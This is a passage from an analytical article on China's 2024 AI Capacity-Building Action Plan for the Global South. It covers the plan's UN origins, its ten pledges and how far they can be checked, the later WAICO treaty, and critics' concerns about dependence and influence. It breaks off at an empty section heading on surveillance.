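# China's 2024 AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All

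## Where the plan came from and what it pledges

The AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All is the Chinese government's offer to help developing countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions that artificial intelligence requires. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, announced it on 25 September 2024 at the United Nations in New York. The short document contains a preamble, five aims and ten actions. China addresses it mainly to the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific.

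The Action Plan has no legal force. China drew it up, no other government signed it, and the UN General Assembly never voted on it. It has a UN document number, A/79/545, because Fu Cong (2024), in his *Letter from the Permanent Representative of China to the United Nations*, sent the text to the Secretary-General on 15 October and asked him to circulate it to the Assembly. China later did the same with a separate document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, as the United Nations' *Letter dated 30 July 2025 addressed to the Secretary-General* (2025) records. Circulation puts a text in front of every member state but binds none of them, including the sender. Fu wrote that China had prepared the Action Plan to implement resolution 78/311, which the Assembly had adopted in July 2024. That resolution is itself only a recommendation. If China drops one of the plan's ten actions,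 other governments have no legal remedy and can only point to the plan's wording.

AI capacity-building means helping a country gain what it needs to use, build and regulate AI. It is meant to close the AI divide, the gap between countries that can build and use advanced AI and those that cannot. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), the UN Secretary-General says that a country with enough AI capacity can raise its productivity and create well-paid jobs, while a country without it may end up only buying systems designed elsewhere or supplying the resources for them. Zhang Linghan, a member of the UN's advisory body on AI, told Global Times in *China announces AI capacity-building action plan* (2024) that capacity includes the ability to keep AI safe as well as to develop it. China is on the well-supplied side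 of the divide. Wei (2024), in *Enhancing AI Capacity Building to Ensure the World Benefits from Digital Dividends*, cites a ministry figure of more than 230 exaflops of computing power at the end of 2023 (one exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).

### From an American resolution to a Chinese plan

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which concerned safe and trustworthy AI for development. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024, according to the UN General Assembly's record of *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* highlights its emphasis on human rights at every stage from design to use. Lederer (2024), in *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN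 resolution*, reported 123 co-sponsors, including China. China had signed on only at the last minute, according to Bloomberg News' *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024).

China then introduced its own resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly adopted on 1 July as resolution 78/311, again without a vote. The resolution covers only civilian uses of AI. In it, the Assembly resolved to bridge the AI divide, but the rest of the text mostly encourages action. It encouraged states to include AI in their national development plans, and the international community to give developing countries more money and technical help. It asked developed countries, and "those developing countries in a position to do so", to step up cooperation through measures such as these: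 policy exchanges, transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms, training, joint research laboratories, capacity-building centres, seminars and workshops. The later Action Plan closely resembles this list. The Assembly also wanted language models to learn from many languages, called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties that developing countries face.

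The line about the business environment was aimed at the United States. Lederer reports that on the day of adoption, Fu criticized a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and chips, and told journalists that such actions did not foster an inclusive environment.

The United States nevertheless co-sponsored the text. Press reports at the time differed on this, some describing American "support" and others co-sponsorship, but the UN General Assembly entry for the draft lists the United States among the sponsors added later, along with the United Kingdom, Japan, Russia and most of the European Union. The entry names 28 states as original sponsors, including China, Zambia, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan, and well over a hundred as later additions. Wang (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, the speech in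 which he announced the Action Plan, gave the number of co-sponsors as 143. A count of the names in the entry comes within one or two of that figure (Gabon and Equatorial Guinea are listed twice).

The value of this support is debatable. Razdan, in *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, called the adoption without a vote a diplomatic win for Beijing, while Bloomberg News judged the resolution "largely symbolic" and more revealing about the contest between China and the United States than about AI in poor countries. Both can be right, since a text that the United States, Iran and Ukraine are all willing to sponsor is unlikely to require much of any of them.

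China moved quickly to show that it would act on the resolution. From 3 to 6 September, it held a first Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Shanghai jointly with the UN (Shanghai Municipal Government, *China and UN collaborate on AI capacity building at Shanghai workshop*, 2024). At the opening, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told participants that a handful of companies, and even fewer countries, held most of the world's AI capacity (United Nations, *Activities of the Secretary-General in China, 2-5 September*). Ma, a Chinese vice foreign minister, told the same audience that the workshop was a "concrete follow-up" to the resolution (*Enhancing AI Capacity Building and Promoting Fair and Inclusive Global AI Governance*, 2024). Ma described a programme of expert lectures, seminars, site visits and conversations with business leaders. Wang later said that nearly 40 countries attended.

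Later that month, at the UN's Summit of the Future, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation with a part on AI. In her *Deputy Secretary-General's message to the High-Level Meeting*, Amina Mohammed, the UN's deputy secretary-general, said that under this part governments agreed to set up an independent scientific panel on AI and to support networks and partnerships that build AI capacity in developing countries. They also asked the Secretary-General for ways to fund such work through voluntary contributions. UN texts with very wide backing therefore already included the idea of helping poorer countries with AI before China put forward its own plan.

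Wang announced the Action Plan a few days after the summit, at a high-level meeting that China and Zambia co-hosted at UN headquarters. Serbian president Aleksandar Vučić, an Indonesian coordinating minister and Zambia's technology minister attended. *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that representatives of more than 80 countries and international organisations were present. This is the host's own count, and the UN Web TV listing, *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence*, confirms the two hosts and the subject but gives no attendance figure. Mohammed thanked both governments for organising the meeting. She did not mention the Action Plan in her prepared remarks, and the multilateral schemes she commended were the UN's own,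 including a proposed Global Fund on AI.

### The title and the five aims

The Chinese title is 人工智能能力建设普惠计划. The first eight characters mean "AI capacity-building" and the last two mean "plan". The two between them, 普惠, combine a character for "general" or "universal" with one for "benefit", so the title means roughly "a plan for AI capacity-building that benefits all". Geopolitechs' *Chinese Foreign Minister at UN*, a newsletter post that translates Wang's speech and reprints the plan's official English text, calls it the "Inclusion Plan". In the bilingual text of the 2025 governance plan, reproduced in the blog post *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025), a phrase containing 普惠 is translated as "inclusive and universally-beneficial". The official English "for Good and for All" closely matches resolution 78/311, in which the Assembly refers to the principle of AI "for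 good for all". The English title also adds "Action", a word that is missing from the Chinese title but does appear in the Chinese title of the 2025 plan.

After the preamble, in which China places the plan under UN coordination and calls on "all parties" to invest more, come the five aims.

The first concerns infrastructure. China wants AI and digital systems in different countries to work together, and the Global South to "truly access AI". Zeng Yi, a Chinese AI researcher who sat on the UN advisory body, calls infrastructure the foundation for everything else in the AI Ethics and Governance Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building Action Plan For Good and For All* (2024), because many low- and middle-income countries lack the necessary hardware and software.

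Industry comes second, under the label "AI Plus", which covers applying AI to manufacturing, farming, the green transition, climate change and biodiversity. The label comes from Chinese domestic policy. Wei traces it to the government work report of March 2024, in which Premier Li Qiang launched an AI Plus Initiative to spread AI through the Chinese economy, modelled on the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign.

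The plan's third aim is to build skills through AI in education, training and exchange of professionals, and a basic public understanding of AI. It separately mentions the digital rights of women and children.

The fourth aim concerns data. China favours a cross-border data flow that is "orderly and free" and "in accordance with the law", but does not specify whose law. It proposes to "explore the possibility" of a global data-sharing platform, and to make data sets more diverse so that AI systems discriminate less.

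The fifth aim is safety. China supports common frameworks under the UN for assessing AI risks that take developing countries' interests into account. It also supports joint risk assessments of AI research and applications.

The Action Plan does not mention "human rights" or technology transfer, both of which appear in General Assembly resolution 78/311. The resolution refers to human rights several times, while the plan covers privacy, non-discrimination and the rights of women and children without using the broader phrase. The resolution also lists technology transfer as one way to close the divide. China offers joint development, shared resources and exchanges of experience.

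### The ten actions

The second half of the document moves from what ought to happen to ten actions that China offers to take. The first is to develop AI infrastructure and build joint laboratories with other countries. The second is to cooperate on developing and applying AI models, especially in poverty reduction, health care, agriculture, education and manufacturing, and to build closer ties in the AI industry and its supply chain. This action is the most plainly commercial of the ten and the only one that gives developing countries no special mention. The third is to apply AI to green development, climate change and biodiversity.

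China's fourth action offers an international platform for cooperation on capacity-building. Chinese companies and industry alliances would use it to share their practices and help build open-source communities, groups that develop software anyone may use and alter. Zeng sees open source as the most direct and transparent way for advanced countries to help others. It can also help companies win users, and the plan mentions an ecosystem covering "various forms of business".

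The next three actions concern teaching. The fifth is to run short and medium-term training programmes for developing countries, with shared teaching materials and exchanges. The sixth is to hold ten workshops and seminars, aimed mainly at developing countries, by the end of 2025. The seventh is to improve public AI literacy through online and in-person teaching, again with particular attention to women and children.

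Two actions deal with data. The eighth is to develop language and data resources for AI. A model trained on little text in a language tends to work badly for its speakers, and Zeng argues that a system needs training data from local sources to reflect local culture. The ninth is to develop data infrastructure and promote "fair and inclusive" use of the world's data. Neither action mentions the global sharing platform that China suggests under the fourth aim.

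In the tenth action, China offers to coordinate AI strategies with other countries, to share its policies and technical practices in testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI, and to address risks jointly. This is the only action that addresses the plan's safety aim, and it is narrower than that aim, which also includes joint risk assessment.

In his speech, Wang grouped the actions under the five aims and shortened them. He left out the joint laboratories and the climate action but kept the ten workshops and their deadline.

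### Which pledges can be checked

A pledge is easy to check when it comes with a number, a date, a budget, a responsible agency or a named recipient. Most of the Action Plan is hard to check. None of its ten actions has a budget, names a ministry or other agency to carry it out, or names a recipient country. The closest they come to naming recipients is "fellow developing countries", a phrase that appears in nine of the ten actions and also places China among the countries it proposes to help. The table lists the actions from most to least checkable, and its last column gives the kind of evidence an outsider could reasonably ask for.

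| Action | Official verb | Number | Deadline | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops and seminars (6) | "will hold" | 10 | End of 2025 | Dated events, with participants |
| Training programmes (5) | "will hold" | None | None | Courses, with enrolment |
| Cooperation platform and open-source communities (4) | "is ready to" | One platform | None | A working platform with foreign users |
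| Infrastructure and joint laboratories (1) | "is ready to" | None | None | Laboratories with named partners and staff |
| Language and data resources (8) | "is ready to" | None | None | Data sets that others can obtain |
| Policy, testing and certification (10) | "is ready to" | None | None | Agreements between regulators, shared test methods |
| Data infrastructure (9) | "is ready to" | None | None | Facilities in operation |
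| Models and applications (2) | "is ready to" | None | None | Systems in use, with results |
| Climate and biodiversity (3) | "is ready to" | None | None | Projects with measured effects |
| Public literacy (7) | "is ready to" | None | None | Surveys before and after |

Only the workshop pledge has both a number and a date, and even that is ambiguous. China promised the ten events "building on" the Shanghai workshop, which suggests ten more but does not rule out counting Shanghai as the first. It set no minimum length or attendance and no required content, so a two-day seminar for a dozen officials would count as much as a month-long course for a hundred engineers. An observer could check in January 2026 whether China had held ten events, but would still know little about whether anyone's capacity had grown.

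The training programmes, the platform, the laboratories and the language resources form a middle group. Each would produce something people could find, such as a list of graduates, a website, a building or a file. But a single example would technically fulfil each pledge, and there is no deadline to miss. The pledges on climate, public literacy, and models and applications are harder to check. China offers to cooperate in these fields, but it was already doing so in some of them, and the text gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so almost any project would count.

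The verbs follow the same pattern. The official English text uses "will" only in the training and workshop actions, and names "the Chinese government" as the actor only there. Elsewhere, the phrase is "is ready to", with "China" as the subject, or "are ready to", with Chinese industries as the subject for part of the fourth action. This does not look like an accident of translation, because the UN's Russian version makes the same distinction in the same places, with *gotov* ("ready") for the offers and the future tense for the courses and workshops. Geopolitechs's unofficial translation of Wang's speech mostly uses "is willing to" where the official version uses "is ready to", which makes the conditional sense clearer.

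Some of this caution is understandable. China cannot promise a joint laboratory by itself, because another government has to want one, find a site and agree on terms, whereas training courses that China runs at its own expense need little more than participants. But China could have promised, without a partner, to release a certain number of language data sets or to open the platform by a certain date, and it did neither. Wang told the meeting that China "will take 10 major actions", a firmer commitment than the plan makes in eight of the ten actions.

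The document also has no arrangement for follow-up, such as a reporting schedule or a body to receive reports. In his speech, Wang proposed a Group of Friends, an informal circle of UN member states, to help implement both the resolution and the plan, but this is not one of the ten actions.

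## China's case for the plan and the forums built around it

Chinese officials have defended the Action Plan mainly in speeches at the UN and in answers to reporters, and they usually begin with rights. In *Opening Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (2025), Fu promised to protect the right of developing countries to develop and use AI "on an equal footing". China argues that this right means little to a country without computers, data or engineers. In October 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun went further, saying that all countries are entitled to the basic capabilities they need to develop AI on their own, according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). If those capabilities are a right, helping a poor country acquire them is closer to a duty than a favour, though Guo did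 not say whose duty it is.

Guo was answering a question about the Progress Report, China's own two-year account of the Action Plan, which it had just released. According to China News Service's report of the same briefing (2026), China treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal in that account. A hospital that pays for a foreign diagnostic system has access, but to be independent in this sense, the country would also need people who could retrain the system on data from local patients, and somewhere to run it. Short courses and workshops can provide only a small part of what this requires.

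Capacity also affects who writes the rules. Guo called AI a "litmus test" for global governance and said the system could not become fairer unless the Global South as a whole grew more capable. This reasoning is fairly strong, because a government with no AI specialists can attend a negotiation on technical standards but cannot easily judge a draft or propose a better one.

China wants the negotiating to happen at the UN, where every state has a seat. Fu told diplomats in July 2026 that China regards the UN as "the main channel and the main platform" for governing AI, China Daily (2026) reported. A few months earlier, in *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu (2026) had said that AI must not become "a game of the rich countries and the wealthy". Guterres has made much the same complaint about the concentration of AI.

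Finally, China objects to export barriers. The Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping issued in October 2023, opposes exclusive groupings that hold back other countries' AI, as well as technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. *Why China's AI vision is winning the Global South* (2026), an opinion piece on the state portal China.org.cn, makes the case most bluntly. It compares AI to nuclear technology, saying that dominant powers often used safety and non-proliferation as pretexts for restricting access to it. It also argues that efforts to tighten controls on chip exports to China fragment supply chains and raise costs for everyone.

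The piece gives no figures for this. The mechanism is plausible, since Chinese companies short of advanced chips have less computing power to sell or share abroad, which leaves buyers with fewer suppliers. But removing controls aimed at China would help Chinese companies before it helped anyone in Lusaka. A ministry that cannot afford a data centre today probably could not afford one at a somewhat lower price either. The piece's argument about openly released Chinese models is stronger, because a university or a small company can adapt them without building its own from scratch.

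Safety is a smaller part of the argument. At the Group of Friends' first meeting in December 2024, Fu said that AI "must always be under human control" and that good development needed security guardrails, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Asked about regulation in July 2026, he warned that too much stifles innovation and that letting companies do as they like exposes societies to danger.

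### From principles to a treaty

The Action Plan was the second step in a series. China has added to it every year since.

| Date | Step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Principles |
| September 2024 | Action Plan | Ten offers of cooperation, mainly to developing countries |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | A wider agenda for all countries, including standards, energy use and safety |
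| 2025 | AI+ International Cooperation Initiative | Fields in which to apply AI jointly |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | A treaty and founding members |
| 17 July 2026 | AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan | Eight actions, issued by named government departments |

Fu summarises the 2023 initiative as the idea that all should discuss AI governance, promote it and share the benefits. The Action Plan turned one part of this, help for poorer countries, into offers. China used its domestic "AI Plus" label abroad for the AI+ initiative. In his 2026 speech, Fu urged AI+ cooperation in public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent training.

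The 2026 plan came from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, together with other departments, as Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026) reports. This is a real difference from the 2024 plan, which assigned none of its ten actions to any agency. The content is more familiar. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the plan (2026) lists the eight actions:

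- supplying good data
- making computing power widely available
- sharing open-source systems
- applying AI in industry
- training people jointly
- building common rules and standards
- cooperating on safety
- directing AI toward good ends

Most of these fields are already in the 2024 text. Xinhua presents the new plan as a response to UN calls for cooperation and does not mention the earlier plan in either of its reports. The later documents, except for the Progress Report, therefore contain little information about what became of particular 2024 offers.

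### WAICO

WAICO is the most ambitious of these steps, because governments join it by treaty. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the founding agreement describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. "Independent" means it is not a UN agency. Its stated aims are to promote international cooperation and governance, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair.

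Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026), published by The Next Web, a technology news site based outside China, gives the same number. Wang Yi signed for China, and the other signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Russia. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and reports ten African and twelve Asian signatories. No European Union member signed, nor did the United States or Britain.

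Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026): Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. This brought the total to 37, and by 9 November Guo put it at 38.

Ratification commits a government to an agreement it has signed. China's legislature ratified this one on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later Guo said that China was the first country to do so and described the organisation as still in preparation, according to Yicai's report of the briefing (2026). Treaties of this kind usually take effect only when enough signatories have ratified them. Xinhua had announced the organisation in July under the headline *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*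 (2026), but four months later it had a treaty, a host city and one ratification, and was not yet operating.

The relationship between WAICO and the Action Plan is less clear than Chinese statements first suggest. In his October answer, Guo listed resolution 78/311, the Group of Friends and the Action Plan as things China had proposed and then carried out. He also invited more countries to join WAICO and explore further ways to cooperate on capacity-building. In November he said that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. The ministry thus presents WAICO as a way to continue the same work, but does not call it a measure under the plan. In Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the 17 July 2026 briefing, his colleague Lin Jian explains WAICO's significance by connecting it to two of Xi's other programmes, the Global AI Governance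 Initiative and the broader Global Governance Initiative, but does not mention the Action Plan.

A reporter had also asked Lin how WAICO would relate to the UN's own AI forums. Lin replied that China had always favoured governing AI within the UN framework and listed its record there, but described no formal tie between the two. Fu gave a fuller answer two weeks later, saying that WAICO would complement the UN through capacity-building, policy dialogue, technical cooperation and applications. If the UN is the main channel because every state has a seat in it, a separate body with 38 founding members needs a further justification. The best available one is that willing countries can start joint projects without waiting for 193 governments to agree. However, China's 2023 initiative backed talks on an international AI body within the UN framework, and China has now built one outside it.

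### How the Group of Friends works

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building is a much looser arrangement, of a kind common at the UN. Any government can start a group of friends by inviting others to a meeting. Such a group can hold briefings, let governments compare positions before a negotiation, and work on a draft that a member later submits to the General Assembly, but it cannot adopt a resolution, spend UN money or bind anyone who attends.

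China and Zambia chair the Group of Friends through their UN ambassadors, Fu and Chola Milambo. UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* describes the group as a follow-up to resolution 78/311, the Global Digital Compact and the Action Plan, and as a platform for UN member states. Neither this description nor Fu's speeches to the group mention a member list, a budget or a secretariat. The two missions seem to run the group themselves, with help from the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a national body for scientists that has co-organised meetings. In April 2025 China and Zambia sent questionnaires to UN members and international organisations, asking what they expected of the group. Fu reported "a lot of feedback" but did not describe it.

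The first meeting took place on 3 December 2024. China Daily reported that representatives of more than 80 other countries came, including the United States, France and the United Kingdom as well as Russia, Brazil, Egypt and Ethiopia. A senior official from Zambia's finance ministry called for support for the group, for closing the AI divide and for backing the UN's role. (China Daily names the official as Emmanuel Pamu, while Lingua Sinica's *China and Zambia Co-Host Inaugural Meeting of Group of Friends* names Prudence Kaoma.)

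The American, French and British presence shows that the meeting was open and that those governments thought it worth sending someone, but not that they joined. Without a member list, it is hard to say what joining would mean, and the figure of 80 is only the attendance on one day. WAICO, by contrast, has signatories on record.

The second gathering, on 6 May 2025, was a side event at the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. China Daily gives the side event's theme as "From Divide to Synergy". According to CAST's *AI capacity-building event hosted by China and Zambia at UN* (2025), more than 70 countries attended, including France and Russia, as did the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology.

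On 5 May 2026 the group held a special meeting on AI in engineering. Chinese scientists gave talks on subjects including disaster prevention and computing in deep space, and a CAST official, Luo Hui, said the aim was to move from "framework consensus" to "sector-specific deep dives". CAST's *Special Meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation* (2026) counted more than 120 people from over 50 countries and international organisations. The Chinese side's own figures therefore show that turnout has shrunk, and the fall is larger than they suggest because the latest count includes organisations. The narrower subject may explain some of the fall.

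At that meeting Fu said the group had held four open meetings and three workshops in China. He announced another workshop for countries in Africa and the Asia-Pacific, to be held in Zhejiang province at the end of the month with UN DESA, the UN's economic and social department. The workshops are the group's most tangible product, but attendance seems to have grown slowly. In May 2025, after two workshops, Fu claimed over 180 participants, and a year later, after three, he claimed nearly 200 representatives. He spoke about WAICO to a larger audience, from more than 70 countries and international organisations, at UN headquarters on 31 July 2026, but the Chinese mission organised that briefing on its own.

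### What partner governments and the UN want from it

Foreign leaders have praised China's AI diplomacy warmly but seldom mentioned the Action Plan. Most of the available quotations come from Chinese state media, which have a strong incentive to choose the most favorable ones and would probably have included more praise for the plan if leaders had offered it.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, commended China's achievements in AI and its leadership in setting up WAICO. Xinhua's *World leaders champion AI development for good purposes, shared benefits* (2026) reports no remarks from him specifically about capacity-building. Thailand's prime minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, thanked China for the conference and for WAICO, and said emerging economies must contribute to AI and not merely consume technology developed elsewhere. This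 is close to China's distinction between access and independence, though Anutin did not credit any Chinese programme with achieving it.

Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, came closest to endorsing the plan. He said China's "multiple global initiatives" had strengthened AI capacity-building, especially for developing countries. The Action Plan is presumably one of these initiatives, but Hun Manet gave no example of what Cambodia had received. He also called for an AI future that respects national sovereignty.

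Guterres called the 2023 initiative a strong message of China's commitment and leadership, and described WAICO as its "natural development". But in the same speech he said that no handful of countries or companies could govern AI, and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". His technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, was more explicit about the UN's role at the Chinese mission's briefing two weeks later. Gill welcomed the Shanghai conference as a step toward making capacity-building an international priority, but said that different initiatives should complement one another and that the UN "should remain the inclusive home for AI governance". Both men support the plan's purpose, but neither endorsed the plan itself in these reports.

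Diplomats at the same briefing made the most specific requests. Pakistan's ambassador, Asim Iftikhar Ahmad, said that developing countries need the data, computing capacity, models, tools and technical support to build and adapt AI themselves, not just access to finished products. He saw WAICO as a place to get these resources.

Zambia, as co-chair of the Group of Friends, has the closest interest of any partner. Milambo told the May 2026 meeting that AI must serve the development priorities of the Global South. Moses Jeres, a counsellor at Zambia's UN mission, was more specific in July. He said that Africa does not lack ambition or talent, but that computing power is the binding constraint for most African countries, which also lack good data and comparable standards. Jeres said that undertakings "on access to computing infrastructure and AI standards frameworks" were "of real consequence",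 but he was referring to those China had just given in Shanghai, nearly two years after it announced the Action Plan.

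## The doubters' case and the replies to it

Few critics have written about the Action Plan itself. Most write about WAICO, China's AI diplomacy as a whole, or the Digital Silk Road, the digital part of China's Belt and Road overseas infrastructure programme. Not all of their criticism applies to the plan. For example, Huawei's agreement to install cameras in Philippine cities, made years before the plan existed, is poor evidence of what an official learns at a workshop in Shanghai.

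### Little money and little that is new

Two researchers at the University of Lodz in Poland are among those who argue that China's promises are thin. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) sorted by subject the passages of 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. AI shared a passage with development 165 times, with governance 121 times and with security 54 times. The diplomats repeatedly used words such as "fairness" and "inclusiveness" with little or no definition, and said little about how anyone would enforce the norms they promoted. The researchers conclude that the vagueness is deliberate, because it lets many governments agree while China commits itself to very little.

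The study's counts cannot show intent, because diplomats from most countries speak in generalities at the UN and the study does not compare China with any other country. But its description fits the Action Plan, which has no budget and only one dated target.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies in Slovakia, calls WAICO "an institutionalized container for AI-related activities already happening bilaterally" in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). She was not discussing the Action Plan, but there is some reason to ask whether the same criticism applies to it. Lingua Sinica's *AI Engagement Activity* records that China and the African Union agreed on a digital technology cooperation centre and 20 digital projects on 5 September 2024, twenty days before Wang announced the plan. If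 China later counts any of these as a result of the plan, it will be counting a commitment it had already made as a new one.

China acknowledges the continuity. When the plan came out, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said it was in line with what China had already done that year, including the UN resolution and the first workshop, according to Geopolitechs' translation. Wang told the UN meeting that China was both an advocate and an implementer. This reply has some merit, because gathering scattered programmes under one heading can make them easier for a small ministry to find and apply to. It would be more convincing if the plan had named someone to do the gathering. Xi's offer of 5,000 AI training places in July 2026 is a partial concession to the critics, because the 2024 training pledge had no such number.

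### The cost of leaving a Chinese supplier

In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), Kenton Thibaut of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, explains how dependence could arise. Thibaut writes that Chinese companies increasingly sell telecom networks, data centres, cloud services and applications as a bundle. Once a government has bought the network, the same supplier's cloud connects to it most easily, and applications made for that cloud then work best. Each purchase makes the next more convenient and a change of supplier more expensive. Chinese state banks and chambers of commerce help arrange the deals. Much of Africa has already bought the network, since Huawei had built around 70 percent of the continent's 4G networks by 2021.

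Thibaut is describing the Digital Silk Road in general, though capacity-building has been part of it since 2023. The argument applies most directly to the Action Plan's offer to build AI infrastructure jointly. It applies less to a two-week course, which creates almost no switching costs.

Many Chinese companies release their AI models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model, then run and alter it. IDSA's *China’s AI Diplomacy and the Global South*, from an Indian defence research institute, says that mass adoption of these models is creating "strategic dependencies". But a university that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told CEIAS that "when anyone can use the weights, no one can charge a durable premium", which makes open models a weak tool for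 trapping customers.

Foreign users may not be able to download future versions. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to keep downloading their models. If downloads were stopped, existing users would keep their copies, but these would soon be outdated. Cloud customers are worse placed because they have no copy of the model on their own machines, and the supplier can raise the price or end the service.

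Some Chinese scholars accept much of this. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a Fudan University report, Cai and Guan (2026) argue that other countries rely on a few states and big companies partly because capital and models are concentrated. That description fits Chinese companies as well as American ones. Shinan Hao of Shanghai International Studies University expects countries' links with China to deepen as they adopt Chinese models and standards. He calls this a possible new phase of the Belt and Road in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*.

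The best reply is that these countries already depend on foreign suppliers. A May 2026 article in The Diplomat, an Asia-Pacific magazine, points out that American platforms set the terms of data governance in many of these markets and take most of the digital value. It says governments are calculating "which form of external dependency is more manageable". For a country that relies on American platforms, adding a Chinese supplier could well reduce its exposure. The advantage lasts only while the country can use both, which bundling makes difficult.

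### Votes, rules and human rights

Basu (2026), in *China’s Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, treats capacity-building and UN diplomacy as two halves of one policy. Exports and training expand China's material power, while UN texts and informal bodies, including the Group of Friends, make its state-centred view of AI governance respectable. (Basu also has the Group of Friends introducing resolution 78/311, which cannot be right, because the Assembly adopted the resolution five months before the group first met.)

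Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, told CEIAS that institutions gradually shape what governments accept as best practice when they train officials, set standards and coordinate research. This influence could work without anyone trading a vote for a favour. For example, an official who learned to regulate AI on a Chinese course may draw on its material when drafting a law. Caster was discussing WAICO, but his account fits the Action Plan's training programmes and its offer to share regulatory practice at least as well.

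Lingua Sinica sees a political expectation in the group's name, since "friendship" in Chinese Communist Party language generally implies accommodating China's core interests. This is weak evidence, since countries that don't use the word this way also run groups of friends. The choice of the UN is stronger evidence, because, as Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło observe, a body with one vote per state and many developing countries is a favourable place for China to pursue its agenda. China's stated belief in equal participation could still be sincere, even though it also serves China's interests.

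Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Eco-Business that it was "really a far-fetched fantasy" to see technical assistance as a chance to impose values, and that China would surely welcome the United States to join in. In his 2024 speech, Wang countered that the governments creating divisions are those that judge everyone by their own values. His reply is a better answer to Western lecturing than to Basu, because it treats human rights as one side's preference, although China's own resolution 78/311 mentions them.

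Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing, but that part of the essay is out of date, because 29 states signed the WAICO agreement two months later. On regulation, the evidence still favours Basu's view that developing countries have not simply adopted China's approach. Ilaria Carrozza, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found in *Discourse and Norms along China's Digital Silk Road* (2025) that Chinese official language presents the Digital Silk Road as a vehicle for "cyber sovereignty", the doctrine that each state should control the digital sphere within its borders. Her later research in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, summarised in IANS's *Southeast Asian nations adopting China's digital tech* (2026), found nobody in government who seemed to look to Beijing for rules. Indonesia's cyber agency bases its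 guidance on an international security standard, and the Philippines modelled its privacy law on the European Union's.

Vietnam is the counter-example, since *The PRC’s Evolving Cyber Laws and Implications for Southeast Asia’s Digital Economy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, says that recent Vietnamese laws mirror China's requirements on keeping data in the country and on government oversight. But Vietnam is also a one-party communist state, and its leaders might have wanted such laws without Chinese help. Carrozza's findings are also limited, because they come mostly from cybersecurity, where Western standards were in place decades before China began to compete. She regards the contest over AI governance as the least settled.

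### Surveillance and content rules

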